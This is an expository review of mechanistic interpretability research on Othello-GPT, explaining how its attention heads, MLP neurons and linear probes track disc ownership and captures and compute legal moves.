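Attention heads may have more trouble passing on old moves than recent ones. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head that attends evenly to 25 moves passes on each at only 1/25 of full strength. That could explain why later layers still improve the result. Mandal found that the model barely got better at recognizing empty squares after layer 1, but among filled squares, the error on the worst square came close to the average only by layer 4. If the signal from a move is sometimes too weak, we would expect this kind of error, in which the model mistakes a filled square for an empty one.

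### Why the signal appears twice

The just-played neurons are somewhat puzzling because the embedding already identifies the square, using at most 60 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions. Each neuron reads that information and writes it again along the EMPTY direction. Lin pointed out that training could have aligned each embedding with its square's EMPTY direction, which would have made the neurons unnecessary, and suggested that the model may store the fact twice because it has spare capacity.

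The probe results suggest that these neurons aren't the only part of the model that marks a newly filled square as filled. Nanda and colleagues measured 98.9% accuracy before the layer-0 MLP had run. If the probe had misclassified the newly filled square on every board, its accuracy could have been at most 63/64, or 98.4%. At least some newly filled squares must therefore be marked as filled before their neurons fire. The neurons could still fix many of the remaining errors, since misclassifying the newly filled square on seven boards out of ten would account for all of them.

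Dropout is an obvious possible explanation for this second copy, but nobody has tested it. He et al. found many features with nearly the same meaning in a model trained without dropout, so redundancy can arise without it. Their model also had features for the current move in the outputs of both the layer-0 attention heads and the layer-0 MLP.

A separate record of the latest move is useful because every capture starts from the disc just placed. In Lin's companion note, a layer-1 neuron that helps to update the colours below A4 receives input from both the A4 embedding and the just-played neuron for A4. The embedding contributes about 1.0 and the layer-0 MLP about 1.1, most of it from the just-played neuron. Later computation therefore uses both records of the move, although it's still unclear why one wouldn't be enough.

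## How disc colours are carried forward from earlier moves

Captures change the colour of discs, so knowing that a square is filled is not enough to tell who owns the disc on it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a baseline that ignores every flip identified the owner of only 65% of discs. The linear probe for MINE and YOURS gets about 97% of discs right, if all its mistakes fall on filled squares.

To close that gap, attention heads can fetch the outcomes of captures that lower layers have already worked out at earlier positions.

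### When to copy and when to swap

Because MINE and YOURS trade places every turn, a head can't always pass a label on as it is. Suppose a head at position t reads the label of a square at position t − d, and the disc there has not changed colour since. If d is even, the same player is to move at both positions, and the label is still correct. If d is odd, the head has to swap it. With m = +1 for MINE and −1 for YOURS, the rule is

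m_t = (−1)^d × m_(t−d)

A head applies the same linear map to every position it reads, so if it copies a square's label from one position, it copies the label from all of them. If a head attended equally to the last two positions, a disc that hadn't changed would contribute +1 from one and −1 from the other, and the two would cancel. The simplest solution is for some heads to attend only to positions an even number of moves back and copy the labels, while others attend only to positions an odd number of moves back and swap them.

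Many heads in Othello-GPT attend only to every second move. They are usually named after MY and YOUR moves, but different authors use these names for opposite groups. We can avoid this ambiguity by describing heads by the distance back to the moves they attend to, as long as the players alternate. Distance 0 is the current position, which holds the move just played.

| Distance | Who made those moves | What the head should do | Name in Hazineh and colleagues | Name in Nanda and colleagues |
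|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, … | the player who has just moved | copy the labels | Their Token | MY |
| 1, 3, 5, … | the player about to move | swap the labels | My Token | YOUR |

### Heads that attend to every second move

Hazineh and colleagues sorted the 64 heads of their eight-layer model by the moves they attend to. The numbers below are percentages of the heads in each layer, with layers counted from 0. "Latest" heads attend to one of the last two moves, and "first" heads attend to the opening move.

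| Layer | Odd distances | Even distances | Latest | First | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 0 | 28.8 | 49.5 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 24.2 |

Heads that attend to alternate moves make up about 70% of all heads and nearly all of those in layers 2 and 3. Each layer has eight heads, so one head is 12.5% of a layer, and the percentages for layers 0 to 5 are all close to multiples of 12.5%. Because these percentages are averages over many games, almost every head in those layers must have fallen into the same category in every game. Layer 0 has three odd-distance heads and two even-distance heads, the same numbers that Nanda and colleagues found when they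 looked in the original model for heads that carry information about A4.

The early heads spread their attention over the whole game, while later ones attend only to the nearest few moves. Other kinds of head appear from layer 4 on. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the colours are mostly determined by then, so less attention is needed to retrieve them. The heads that attend to the opening move may be inactive, since heads in other transformers tend to attend to the first token when they have no information to retrieve.

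The same alternating pattern appears in a one-layer model. Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang plotted the attention of its eight heads in *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*. Head 3 gave almost no weight to the current position, so it attends to odd distances, while head 4 gave that position substantial weight, so it attends to even ones.

These heads can record who placed each disc, but they can't copy or swap colours, because a first-layer head receives only each move and its place in the sequence. A disc placed an even number of moves ago came from the player who has just moved, so an even-distance head can mark it as YOURS, and an odd-distance head can mark a disc as MINE. The first layer of the full model can use its heads in the same way, and later layers can use the same attention pattern for colours that take captures into account.

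Chiu and colleagues also studied what the one-layer model's heads write by computing the eigenvalues of each head's combined value and output matrix, W_O W_V. Mostly positive eigenvalues would suggest that a head copies its input. They found about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, with no visible structure, and called the result a mystery. The explanation may be that these heads turn a vector for a move into a vector for a disc's owner, which doesn't require the two vectors to point the same way.

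### Why the pattern hardly changes between games

A head needs to tell odd positions from even ones to attend to every second move. To see how a head in layer 1 of their smaller model does this, He et al. split its attention score between move 14 and move 13 into contributions from pairs of features, one from each position. The largest contributions came from pairs in which one feature indicated that Black played move 14 and the other that White played move 13. Some of these features came from the learned position embeddings, and others were layer-0 features for the colour of the move.

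None of this depends on which squares the players chose, so the attention pattern should be nearly the same in every game. The low average variance reported in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a 2025 post by Jim Maar, is consistent with this. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026, which is small next to a weight of 0.3 but not next to the 0.04 that a head would give each of 25 moves if it spread its attention evenly. In *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, Lin also found relatively constant patterns in three layer-0 heads. The signal from those heads changed because of what they read at each position.

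This scheme fails when a player forfeits a turn. The other player then moves twice in a row, so an even distance no longer means that the same player is to move, and nothing in the input marks the pass. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the model's top choice was legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% over all positions. Illegal choices were about 20 times as common after a pass, which is what we'd expect if the model relies on alternation. But passes also tend to come late in the game, when the model does worse in general, so alternation may not explain the whole difference.

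A transformer head can also search for a particular move instead of attending in a fixed pattern. In an eight-layer model trained on 6-by-6 Othello, one layer-2 head searches for a move on D5. If it finds one, it attends to that move and marks D5 as filled. Otherwise it mostly attends to the first position and marks D5 as EMPTY. The EMPTY direction for D5 accounts for more than half of the variance in the head's output. It is odd that the model uses a head for this, since information about which squares are empty is already available after layer-0 attention. The head tracks whether D5 is filled, not its colour, so it doesn't contradict the division between copying and swapping. From just after layer-0 attention through layer 6, a linear probe perfectly separated odd and even positions in the same model, so the information that alternating heads need is easy to read.

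### A copy and a swap on one board

He and colleagues examined a case in which both operations contribute to the same part of the board. White had just played move 8 and captured the disc on c-3. The most active feature in the output of layer-2 attention represented six squares around d-3, and the researchers traced it back to the positions that supplied it. Their paper uses "mine" for the player who has just moved, so the labels below are the reverse of theirs.

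| Source | Distance | Discs | Label at the source | Label at move 8 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6 | 2 | white, d-2 | YOURS | YOURS | 5 |
| Move 7 | 1 | black, three discs from c-2 to e-4 | YOURS | MINE | 2 |
| Move 8 | 0 | white, c-3 and d-4 | YOURS | YOURS | 5 |

Head 5 copied labels from distances 0 and 2, and head 2 swapped them from distance 1. In each row, the listed head supplied between 105% and 113% of the attention layer's contribution, so the other heads combined had a small opposite effect. The labels from move 8 already reflected the capture of c-3, which the layer-1 MLP had detected.

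This example is very clear, but it comes from a single position in one game. The three contributions made up only a small part of the feature's total activation. According to He and colleagues, most of the remaining contributors had the same or nearly the same meaning.

### The previous colour circuit

Maar proposed a more general account of these heads and called it the previous colour circuit. In this account, attention brings in the colour each disc had before the latest move. The MLP then only has to add the new disc and flip the ones the move captured.

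In this account, even-distance heads copy colours and odd-distance heads swap them. Nearer moves get more attention than distant ones, and a move has more influence on a square's colour if it captured the disc there. The FLIPPED direction marks these captures. A disc that has just been captured is always YOURS, so a head that reads FLIPPED should write YOURS from an even distance and MINE from an odd one.

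Maar tested this on the weights by passing the board directions through each head's value and output matrices and comparing the results with the colour direction. The results largely matched the prediction, and FLIPPED had the largest effect on the colour written. Maar also expected some heads to write that a disc was not flipped, because a move can't capture a disc that already belongs to the player making it, but this prediction was less well supported.

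It makes sense for captures to count for more, because a disc's colour depends only on the last move that placed or captured it. The disc is YOURS if that move was an even number of steps ago and MINE if it was an odd number. This last move differs from square to square and from game to game, so a head with a fixed attention pattern cannot single it out.

It doesn't have to, as long as nearer moves weigh more. Players can capture only their opponent's discs, so the moves that changed any one disc alternate between Black and White. Their contributions to its colour therefore alternate in sign. If the contributions have sizes w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, starting from the most recent, the total is

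w₁ − w₂ + w₃ − w₄ + …

When each term is smaller than the one before, this sum always has the sign of its first term. Attention that fades with distance would therefore give the right colour for every disc, provided the heads received every placement and capture at the same strength.

In practice, the record is incomplete because lower layers miss some captures. The ordinary MINE and YOURS labels at other positions can help fill the gaps, and they also keep an old disc's colour available long after the move that set it. But labels from before a disc's last capture are out of date and count towards the wrong colour. He and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that these labels cause some of their model's illegal moves when later labels and the signals for flipped discs aren't strong enough to outweigh them.

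### Square D3 at position 19

Maar's main example follows D3 through layer 1. Black captured the disc on D3 at position 16, and it was still black after position 18, but the model represented it as white at position 18. At position 19, with Black about to move, the probe classified D3 as YOURS before layer-1 attention and as MINE after it. Direct attribution, split by head and by earlier position, supported the idea that the capture at position 16 caused the change.

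A calculation with invented weights, and invented readings at positions 15 and 17, shows how this can happen. Suppose the last four positions before 19 get attention weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a capture triples a position's influence.

| Position | Reading of D3 | Label there | Label for position 19 | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | white | YOURS | YOURS | 1 |
| 16 | black, just captured | YOURS | MINE | 2 × 3 = 6 |
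| 17 | black | MINE | MINE | 3 |
| 18 | white (an error) | MINE | YOURS | 4 |

MINE wins by 9 to 5. Without the extra influence of the capture, the score would be tied at 5 each, and the error at position 18 could decide the outcome. Maar describes the real computation similarly, as a kind of weighted average over the last ten or so moves. It mostly carries over the board from the previous move but can also correct mistakes in that board.

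White's move at position 19 captured D3, so the disc was YOURS once the move was complete. Attention had changed the reading from right to wrong by supplying the colour from before the capture, which is why that colour is called "previous". The layer-1 MLP then detected the capture and changed the label back to YOURS. A probe applied between the attention layer and the MLP would show an error, even though both parts had worked correctly.

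The heads can only copy information that lower layers have already computed, so one round of copying is rarely enough. Maar plotted the probe's accuracy on filled squares for every layer and position. In each layer, accuracy was very high up to some point in the game and then started to drop.

### How well the circuit matches real attention

Maar tested the account on a larger scale by running 64,000 games with a simplified input to the attention layers. This input was the residual stream projected onto the space spanned by the MINE, YOURS and FLIPPED directions and the average residual stream. Maar then applied the linear probes to the resulting attention output and checked how often they gave the same colour as for the original output, leaving out empty squares.

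The two agreed 81.8% of the time with the full set of directions and 76.8% with the FLIPPED direction alone, so captures account for most of the agreement. For some combinations of layer, position and square, agreement with the full set reached 97%. Maar did not recall values that high for FLIPPED alone, which is why the circuit is named after the previous colour and not the last flip.

These percentages measure agreement with the model's own attention, not with the true board, so a circuit that copied the attention layer's mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them. It's also hard to judge 81.8% without a baseline. Always answering YOURS would probably beat 50%, because the player who has just moved has captured at least one disc and so tends to own more than half the discs on the board. The directions kept in the full test also span over a third of the stream's 512 dimensions.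 Running the same test with a random space of that size would show how much of the agreement depends on these particular directions.

Maar calls the circuit a rough approximation because the real attention layers do something more complicated. Nearly one reading in five differed between the two, and the match varied a lot with the layer, the point in the game and whether the square was on the edge of the board. Part of the mismatch may come from the test, because Maar forgot to include the direction that marks a newly placed disc. If a disc has never been captured, its placement is the only move that set its colour.

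That omission could matter more on the rim of the board. A disc in the middle can be captured along four lines, but a disc on an edge can be captured only along that edge, and a disc in a corner can't be captured at all. The FLIPPED direction therefore has fewer captures to represent on the rim. Maar found that the MINE and YOURS directions had a stronger effect there, as we would expect if the heads have to rely on ordinary labels instead.

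Different heads also cover different parts of the board, as Maar found by measuring how strongly each head in the first four layers turns a FLIPPED signal into a colour. One possible reason is that a head can pass on only 64 numbers from each position, which would be just enough for one colour per square and leave no room for a separate record of captures.

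## How the discs flipped by a move are recorded

Attention can bring in the colour each disc had before the latest move, but that move changes some of the colours, so the model must also compute which discs the move captured and mark them as YOURS. The MLP layers seem to do most of this computation. Researchers have found a direction for captured discs and traced a few neurons that respond to captures, but it is still unclear how orderly the computation is.

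### A probe for captured discs

Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify each square as FLIPPED or NOT-FLIPPED, depending on whether the latest move had flipped the disc there. They otherwise trained it in the same way as the probe for MINE and YOURS.

Accuracy would be a poor measure for this probe because most squares don't flip on any given move. If a move captures two discs, a probe that always answers NOT-FLIPPED is right on 62 of 64 squares, or 96.9%, without finding a single capture. Nanda and colleagues therefore reported the F1 score:

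F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a flipped disc that the probe labels FLIPPED, a miss is one that it labels NOT-FLIPPED, and a false alarm is any other square that it labels FLIPPED. Squares correctly labelled NOT-FLIPPED don't enter the formula, so the probe that never finds a flipped disc scores 0. A probe with two hits, one false alarm and one miss scores 4/6, or about 67%.

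| Residual stream | x⁰ | x¹ | x² | x³ | x⁴ | x⁵ | x⁶ | x⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for FLIPPED (%) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

The first column probably describes the residual stream after layer 0, as it does for the MINE/YOURS probe.

The probe's best score is 97.1%, which means it finds about 97 of every 100 flipped discs if its misses and false alarms are equally common. The score then falls slightly in the later layers, where the model is mostly computing legal moves. Legal moves depend on who owns each disc now, not on when it was last flipped, so these layers may not need to preserve the record of flips.

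### What happens when the direction is subtracted

To test whether the model uses this direction, Nanda and colleagues picked a random disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its FLIPPED direction from the residual stream. If later computation depends on the direction, the model should then predict moves as though the disc had kept its old colour. The model averaged 1.686 errors without the edit and 0.486 with it, measured against the legal moves on the board with that disc unflipped.

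As in the experiment with erased discs, the errors include both missing legal moves and included illegal ones. The test uses as many of the model's top moves as there are legal moves, so each missing legal move is replaced by exactly one illegal move. The edit therefore reduced the number of illegal moves among these top moves from about 0.84 per position to 0.24.

That removes 71% of the errors, a large effect. Pushing a disc's label directly along the MINE or YOURS direction works better, reducing the errors from 2.723 to 0.10. The comparison is rough because the two tests change different sets of squares, but we'd expect a gap if the legal moves depend on MINE and YOURS and the FLIPPED direction is just one of several influences on those labels.

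The problem with this test is that every disc that has just flipped is YOURS, so a probe trained to find flipped discs may learn a direction that partly overlaps with YOURS. Subtracting that direction would then make the disc look less like YOURS even if no later layer used FLIPPED. Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* removes this overlap by making the FLIPPED direction orthogonal to YOURS before measuring how attention heads use it. Repeating the subtraction with the orthogonal direction would be a cleaner test.

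The test also can't locate the components that read the direction. Nanda and colleagues found that editing along board directions changed the model's predictions only when they edited enough layers, possibly because earlier information remains in the residual stream or because later layers undo the edits.

The model's record of flipped discs is a little surprising because it gives the difference between two consecutive boards. A program would need that difference to update the board move by move, but Othello-GPT can't work that way. Nanda and colleagues called the FLIPPED direction "a hint for the rest of the board circuit". One possible use is in the previous colour circuit, where attention heads at later positions can read FLIPPED to determine which player last captured a disc.

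### Neurons that respond to captures

The first evidence that MLP layers detect captures came from a single board position in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Nanda projected the output of each attention and MLP layer onto the colour direction of every square. The MLP layers contributed almost nothing to most squares, but strongly affected a stripe of discs in the middle of the board that the opponent had just captured. Nanda guessed that the MLPs detect when a disc is captured and attention combines the results.

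Maar found a neuron that fits this guess in the D3 example. Attention supplied the disc's old colour, and the layer-1 MLP then corrected it by marking the disc as FLIPPED and YOURS. Maar used direct attribution to trace the correction to one neuron, L1N1411.

The neuron's input weights suggest that it fires when a player puts a disc on F5, G6 or H7 and captures everything between that disc and C2, which the same player already owns. With columns counted from 0, as in Maar's post, these squares lie on one diagonal:

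C2 – D3 – E4 – F5 – G6 – H7

E4 is missing from the list of moves because it is one of the four centre squares, where nobody can play. All three moves capture both D3 and E4, so it makes sense for them to share a neuron.

A capture requires a new disc at one end of a line, a disc of the same colour at the other end, and an unbroken run of opposing discs between them. A neuron can approximate this test with a weighted sum. For example, if each of three conditions adds 1 to the neuron's input and the bias is −2.5, the total is positive only when all three hold.

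He et al. traced a capture of this kind in their smaller model. White had played d-2 at move 6 and Black c-3 at move 7. White then captured c-3 by playing b-4 at move 8. A feature in the output of the layer-1 MLP marked the captured disc, and its three largest inputs were layer-0 attention features for these three moves. The layer-0 heads supplied each disc's owner and square, and the MLP acted as an AND gate on this information.

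This capture was easy to detect because none of the three discs had changed colour since being placed. Their colours therefore depended only on who had played them, which layer-0 attention can supply. If one of the discs had flipped earlier, the model would first have had to detect that capture in a lower layer or at an earlier position. This dependence on earlier captures would explain why the FLIPPED probe keeps improving for several layers.

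He and colleagues also found layer-0 features that combine a move with the direction of the capture. One is active when a move on c-1 flips the disc to its right, and another when the move flips the disc diagonally above and to the right. They present these circuits as case studies on particular inputs and don't claim that the model always works this way.

A neuron that fires when a disc flips doesn't necessarily record the flip. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looked for neurons whose activity best matched the condition that G2 had just flipped. Of the top four, two wrote the feature for G2 being YOURS, and the other two had different functions related to that square. Researchers therefore need to look at output weights as well as activations to identify the neurons that update the board.

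### One neuron and the column below A4

The most detailed account of such an update is Jennifer Lin's case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. Lin searched game 0 for the earliest move at which one layer changed the model's representation of a square, and chose C4 at move 5 (games and moves are numbered from 0). The probe gave MINE and YOURS roughly equal probability after layer 0, then correctly identified the disc as YOURS after layer 1.

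Lin projected each part of the residual stream after layer 1 onto the "C4 is mine" direction:

| Component | Contribution to "C4 is mine" |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering layer 1 | −0.07 |
| Layer-1 attention | +0.19 |
| Layer-1 MLP | −0.77 |

The MLP was clearly responsible for the change. Neuron L1N421 supplied about 37% of it, and the next two neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, supplied about another 30%. These two also push several squares below A4 towards YOURS.

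A player had just put a disc on A4, at the top of the board. The output weights of L1N421 mark the three squares below it, B4, C4 and D4, as YOURS. To see whether it did this consistently, Lin looked at 50 games. The neuron fired when a player filled A4 in 44 of them, and in each of the other six, B4 or C4 was empty at that point. Lin summarised the behaviour as a rule:

If a player has just filled A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as YOURS.

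The rule needs no condition for D4 because D4 is a centre square, which always has a disc on it.

These conditions are weaker than the rules of Othello. A disc on A4 captures B4 and C4 only if both belong to the other player and the unbroken run of that player's discs ends at a disc of the player who moved, on D4 or further down the column. L1N421 seems to require only that the squares are occupied. Cao and colleagues describe Lin's finding as a circuit for the flanking rule, in which a neuron fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs. The evidence in Lin's note doesn't fully support that description, because the neuron also fires when A4 captures nothing in that column.

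The update is still a good guess, because a move on A4 has to capture something and a filled column leading down to the centre is one of the few places where it can. The neuron fired in 44 games, and B4 and C4 were both YOURS after the move in 37 of them (84%). This count leaves out D4, so the complete update was probably right somewhat less often.

### What turns the neuron on and off

Lin then split the input to L1N421 to find out why it fired in game 0 but not in game 11, where a player filled A4 while B4 was still empty.

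| Source of the input | Game 0, move 5 (B4 filled) | Game 11, move 28 (B4 empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial residual stream | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Layer-0 attention | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Layer-0 MLP | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Layer-1 attention | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.47 |

In game 0, the A4 token and its just-played neuron together supplied about 60% of the input. Lin multiplied this by the neuron's 37% share of the change and concluded that the simple signal "A4 was just played" explains 20 to 25% of the new reading of C4.

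So the path Lin traced accounts for under a quarter of one update to one square. The largest single input came from layer-0 attention, spread about equally over the eight heads, and Lin did not try to interpret it.

In game 11, the just-played neuron for A4 still raised the input to L1N421, but another layer-0 neuron, L0N377, lowered it by more. L0N377 fires when a player fills A4 while B4 is empty. When B4 is already filled, L0N377 stays off, so L1N421 can fire.

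L0N377 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The layer-0 MLP's contribution fell by 1.70 between the two games, but the direct contribution of layer-0 attention also fell by 1.30. The heads therefore seem to affect L1N421 by a second route that bypasses L0N377, although some of the drop could have other causes because the games are different and at different stages. The second route might also help explain game 36, where L1N421 stayed off because C4 was empty, even though B4 was filled. Lin expected a similar mechanism there but didn't look for it.

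### When the rule is wrong

In 7 of the 50 games, L1N421 fired even though B4 or C4 was MINE, because the move on A4 had captured discs along another line. In these games, the neuron pushed at least one square towards the wrong owner. Lin followed the affected squares through the layers, counting a label as settled once the probe gave it a probability above 80%.

The probe's final label was correct in every game. The label settled to MINE after layer 1 in one game, after layer 3 in four and after layer 4 in two. In game 12, the label for C4 was still YOURS after layer 2, uncertain after layer 3 and MINE after layer 4.

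Lin thinks L1N421 misfires and later layers correct the error. This fits most of the cases, but the neuron can't be the only cause of the error. In two of the seven games, the probe already classified one of the squares as YOURS after layer 0, before the neuron had run. In game 47, the probe classified the square as MINE by the end of layer 1, so other components in that layer must have outweighed the misfire. Switching off L1N421 in these games would show how much of the delay it causes, but Lin only traced contributions.

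### A bag of heuristics

Lin ended the note by conjecturing that this rule is one of very many, and that the model works out the board by adding up their contributions. Lin and three co-authors developed the idea later in 2024 and called it a "bag of heuristics". In this view, Othello-GPT finds captures with a large collection of rules rather than a compact procedure. Each rule involves a few particular squares and is right most of the time, and the model arrives at the correct board because the errors tend to cancel.

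The A4 rule is the researchers' main example of how the model computes disc ownership, and the neuron doesn't apply the same rule to other parts of the board. They also ran the linear probe after every layer and found that the probability for a square often rose and fell several times between layers 0 and 4, as we would expect if many imperfect rules gave conflicting results. But they used a probe trained on layer 6 at every layer, and acknowledged that probes trained separately for each layer might give somewhat different results. They also could not rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside the heuristics.

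The hypothesis fits Lin's case study well, but this may be weak evidence for it. If enough rules can contribute to a square, some combination of them can account for almost any sequence of readings. A stronger test would be to collect the rules and check whether together they reproduce the model's board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fitted a decision tree to every MLP neuron to predict its activation from the board, the latest move and the squares that move flipped. The trees worked best in layers 5 and 6, where many neurons identify legal moves. Layers 0 to 4, where most of the board computation happens, appeared to be more distributed.

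The early layers may still use heuristics, since each tree could check at most four conditions in a row and a capture of three discs already involves five squares. The trees could use the list of flipped squares as a shortcut, but only for neurons that respond to the result of a capture. Still, the neurons that compute the board are evidently harder to describe with short rules than the ones that read it.

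### Maar's test of exact flipping rules

Maar tested a stricter version of the idea, that particular neurons carry out exact capturing rules. L1N1411 looked like a good example, and Maar had seen similar patterns in the weights of other neurons. In two randomly chosen cases where a square went from NOT-FLIPPED to FLIPPED, direct attribution pointed to a single neuron whose weights looked as expected.

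Each of Maar's rules has three parts: a square that is already YOURS, a direction, and the number of MINE discs that the new disc captures between itself and that square. For example, a rule might apply when a new disc captures two MINE discs to its left and the disc after them is YOURS.

Each possible rule specifies the square of the new disc and the square at the other end of the line, with at least one square between them. An 8-by-8 board has 1,036 such ordered pairs, and 960 remain after removing those that put the new disc on a centre square. One MLP layer has 2,048 neurons, so it could have a separate neuron for every rule.

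To match neurons to rules, Maar ran 10,000 games and compared each neuron's average activation when a rule applied with its average when it didn't. Maar counted a neuron as matching the rule if the first average was more than 0.17 above the second. The model's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron that passes this test must have a positive average when the rule applies.

But the threshold is fairly lenient. A neuron that averages 1.0 when the rule applies and 0.8 otherwise would pass, even though it is active most of the time. Most rules matched no neurons or a handful, but some matched very many, especially in later layers.

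Maar then tested whether the matched neurons were enough to flip the right discs. For a given move, the program found the rules that applied, kept the neurons matched to those rules and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. Maar applied the FLIPPED probe to both the altered run and the original, and checked how often the two agreed on squares whose reading had changed in that layer. As a baseline, Maar replaced every neuron's activation with its average.

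Keeping the matched neurons did no better than this baseline, except in later layers. The improvement there is weak evidence for the rules, because so many neurons matched that much of the MLP was kept. A version of the test that set each matched neuron to its average activation under the rule didn't support the hypothesis either.

Maar had expected the experiment to work, and considered the result mild evidence against the claim that individual neurons perform interpretable rules. Maar acknowledged testing only one type of rule and thought the matching criterion could have been stricter. A bug was also possible, because Maar had checked the code thoroughly on only one example, the capture involving L1N1411, where it worked. Maar suggested repeating the test on a single square or rule and examining the failures, which seems like the right next step.

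Even if the code was correct, the test is more likely to count against exact rules than against a bag of heuristics, because it keeps only the neurons that support the captures that happened and removes everything that normally corrects them. Suppose a disc on A4 captures only B4, because C4 already belongs to the player who moved. L1N421 would fire and also push D4 towards YOURS, whoever owns it. Other neurons can counteract this in the full model, but the ablation would remove them unless they matched the same rule.

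The test also measures success only with the FLIPPED probe. Lin's case study measured what L1N421 writes about ownership, not what it writes along FLIPPED. A neuron that corrects a disc's owner without marking the disc as FLIPPED would help the model track the board, but Maar's experiment would not detect that contribution.

Maar's result is therefore evidence against the idea that each capture has a few dedicated neurons that can record the flipped discs on their own. It provides much less evidence about whether many unreliable rules do this together. Lin's numbers had already suggested that several neurons contribute, since the strongest one supplied only 37% of the change on C4.

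### Why one exact flip calculator wouldn't fit

One reader of the 2024 work by Lin and co-authors gave a reason to expect the network's method of computing flips to be messy. A programmer might want a single part of the network to decide which discs a move flips. To do this exactly, that part would need to know who owns the discs on the board, which depends on which discs earlier moves flipped. It would therefore need its own past results as input.

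A calculator in layer 3 could never use its own results for earlier moves, because each layer of a transformer can read only what lower layers wrote at earlier positions. Any information it uses about earlier boards must therefore be only partly computed. The reader suggested that in Othello-GPT this means "probably true based on heuristics".

The argument rules out a single calculator in one place, but not several copies in successive layers. A copy in layer 2 could use the captures found in layer 1, and a copy in layer 3 could use those found in layer 2. Each copy could apply the exact rules to the best board available so far. Its result would be correct whenever lower layers had already settled the relevant discs, and errors would build up in long games, where more captures depend on earlier ones. Maar found that each layer's board is accurate up to some point in the game and then gets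 worse, which is compatible with both this scheme and a bag of heuristics.

The same reader also doubted that a general rule would be simpler than a long list of specific ones. A program can check every line on the board with one loop, but a transformer has to check them all in the same pass, so a general rule would still need a separate copy for every place where a capture can happen.

Another reader went further and suggested that a list of rules could be one algorithm written out square by square, if a short description generates the whole list. Circuits that add two numbers quickly in parallel, for example, look like many small local checks but together carry out an exact algorithm. One could test this idea in Othello-GPT by comparing L1N421 with its counterparts on the other edges of the board. If they check the same conditions in the same way, the rules have more structure than the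 word "bag" suggests.

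## How the board is turned into legal moves

Once the residual stream holds the board, MLP layers can work out the legal moves within a single token position, because legality depends only on the current board. Updating the board is different because captures depend on earlier captures, so the model has to pass partial results from one token position to the next.

For a square s, the rule is

legal(s) = EMPTY(s) AND (line₁(s) OR line₂(s) OR … OR line₈(s))

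with one line for each of the eight directions. A line is complete when the squares leading away from s hold one or more YOURS discs in a row, followed directly by a MINE disc.

Columns in this section are numbered from 0, as in most work on these neurons, so C0 is the leftmost square of row C.

### Why a weighted sum is not enough

The unembedding is a linear map, so each move's logit is a weighted sum of what is in the residual stream. Four boards are enough to show that legality is not a weighted sum of board directions, so the model needs further computation after the board is complete. The four boards differ only in two squares on the diagonal that starts at C0 and two squares in C0's row. C0 is empty on all four, and no other line makes it legal.

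| Board | D1 | E2 | C1 | C2 | Is C0 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YOURS | MINE | EMPTY | EMPTY | yes, along the diagonal |
| 2 | EMPTY | EMPTY | YOURS | MINE | yes, along the row |
| 3 | YOURS | EMPTY | YOURS | EMPTY | no |
| 4 | EMPTY | MINE | EMPTY | MINE | no |

A weighted sum assigns a number to each state of each square, and a board's score is the total of the numbers for the states on it. D1 is YOURS on one of boards 1 and 2 and EMPTY on the other, and the same is true of boards 3 and 4. The other three squares also match between the two pairs. The scores of boards 1 and 2 therefore add up to the same total as the scores of boards 3 and 4, whatever the weights are.

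No threshold t can separate the legal boards from the illegal ones by score. If legal boards scored above t and illegal boards didn't, the scores of boards 1 and 2 would add up to more than 2t and those of boards 3 and 4 to at most 2t, but the two totals are equal. The XOR argument against linear colour probes works in much the same way.

Mathematicians call a yes-or-no function a threshold function if it can be computed by comparing a weighted sum with a fixed number. In *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions*, Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2018) state that a function is not a threshold function exactly when some collection of "yes" inputs has the same sum as an equally large collection of "no" inputs, with repeats allowed. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) uses the smallest version of this test, in which two "yes" inputs with the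 same sum as two "no" inputs are enough to show that a function is not a threshold function. The four boards above meet this condition.

The argument assumes that all four boards can occur in play. This seems safe for at least some such set, since every playable square has three or more directions with room for a capture and the rest of the board can vary. A weighted sum could still give a reasonable guess, because an empty square next to many YOURS discs is more likely to be legal. But to get every case right, the model needs a non-linear step between the board and the logits. Heads with nearly fixed attention patterns mostly apply linear maps, so the MLP neurons are the obvious candidates for that step.

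### What a single neuron can detect

A neuron takes a weighted sum and applies a switch-like function, so it can approximate any threshold function. *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (2019) lists AND and OR among the standard examples of threshold functions. One neuron can therefore detect when C0 is EMPTY, D1 is YOURS and E2 is MINE.

One neuron can even cover lines of different lengths, as long as they run in the same direction. With Y₁ meaning that the first square along the line is YOURS, M₂ that the second is MINE, and so on, the condition is

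EMPTY AND Y₁ AND (M₂ OR (Y₂ AND (M₃ OR …)))

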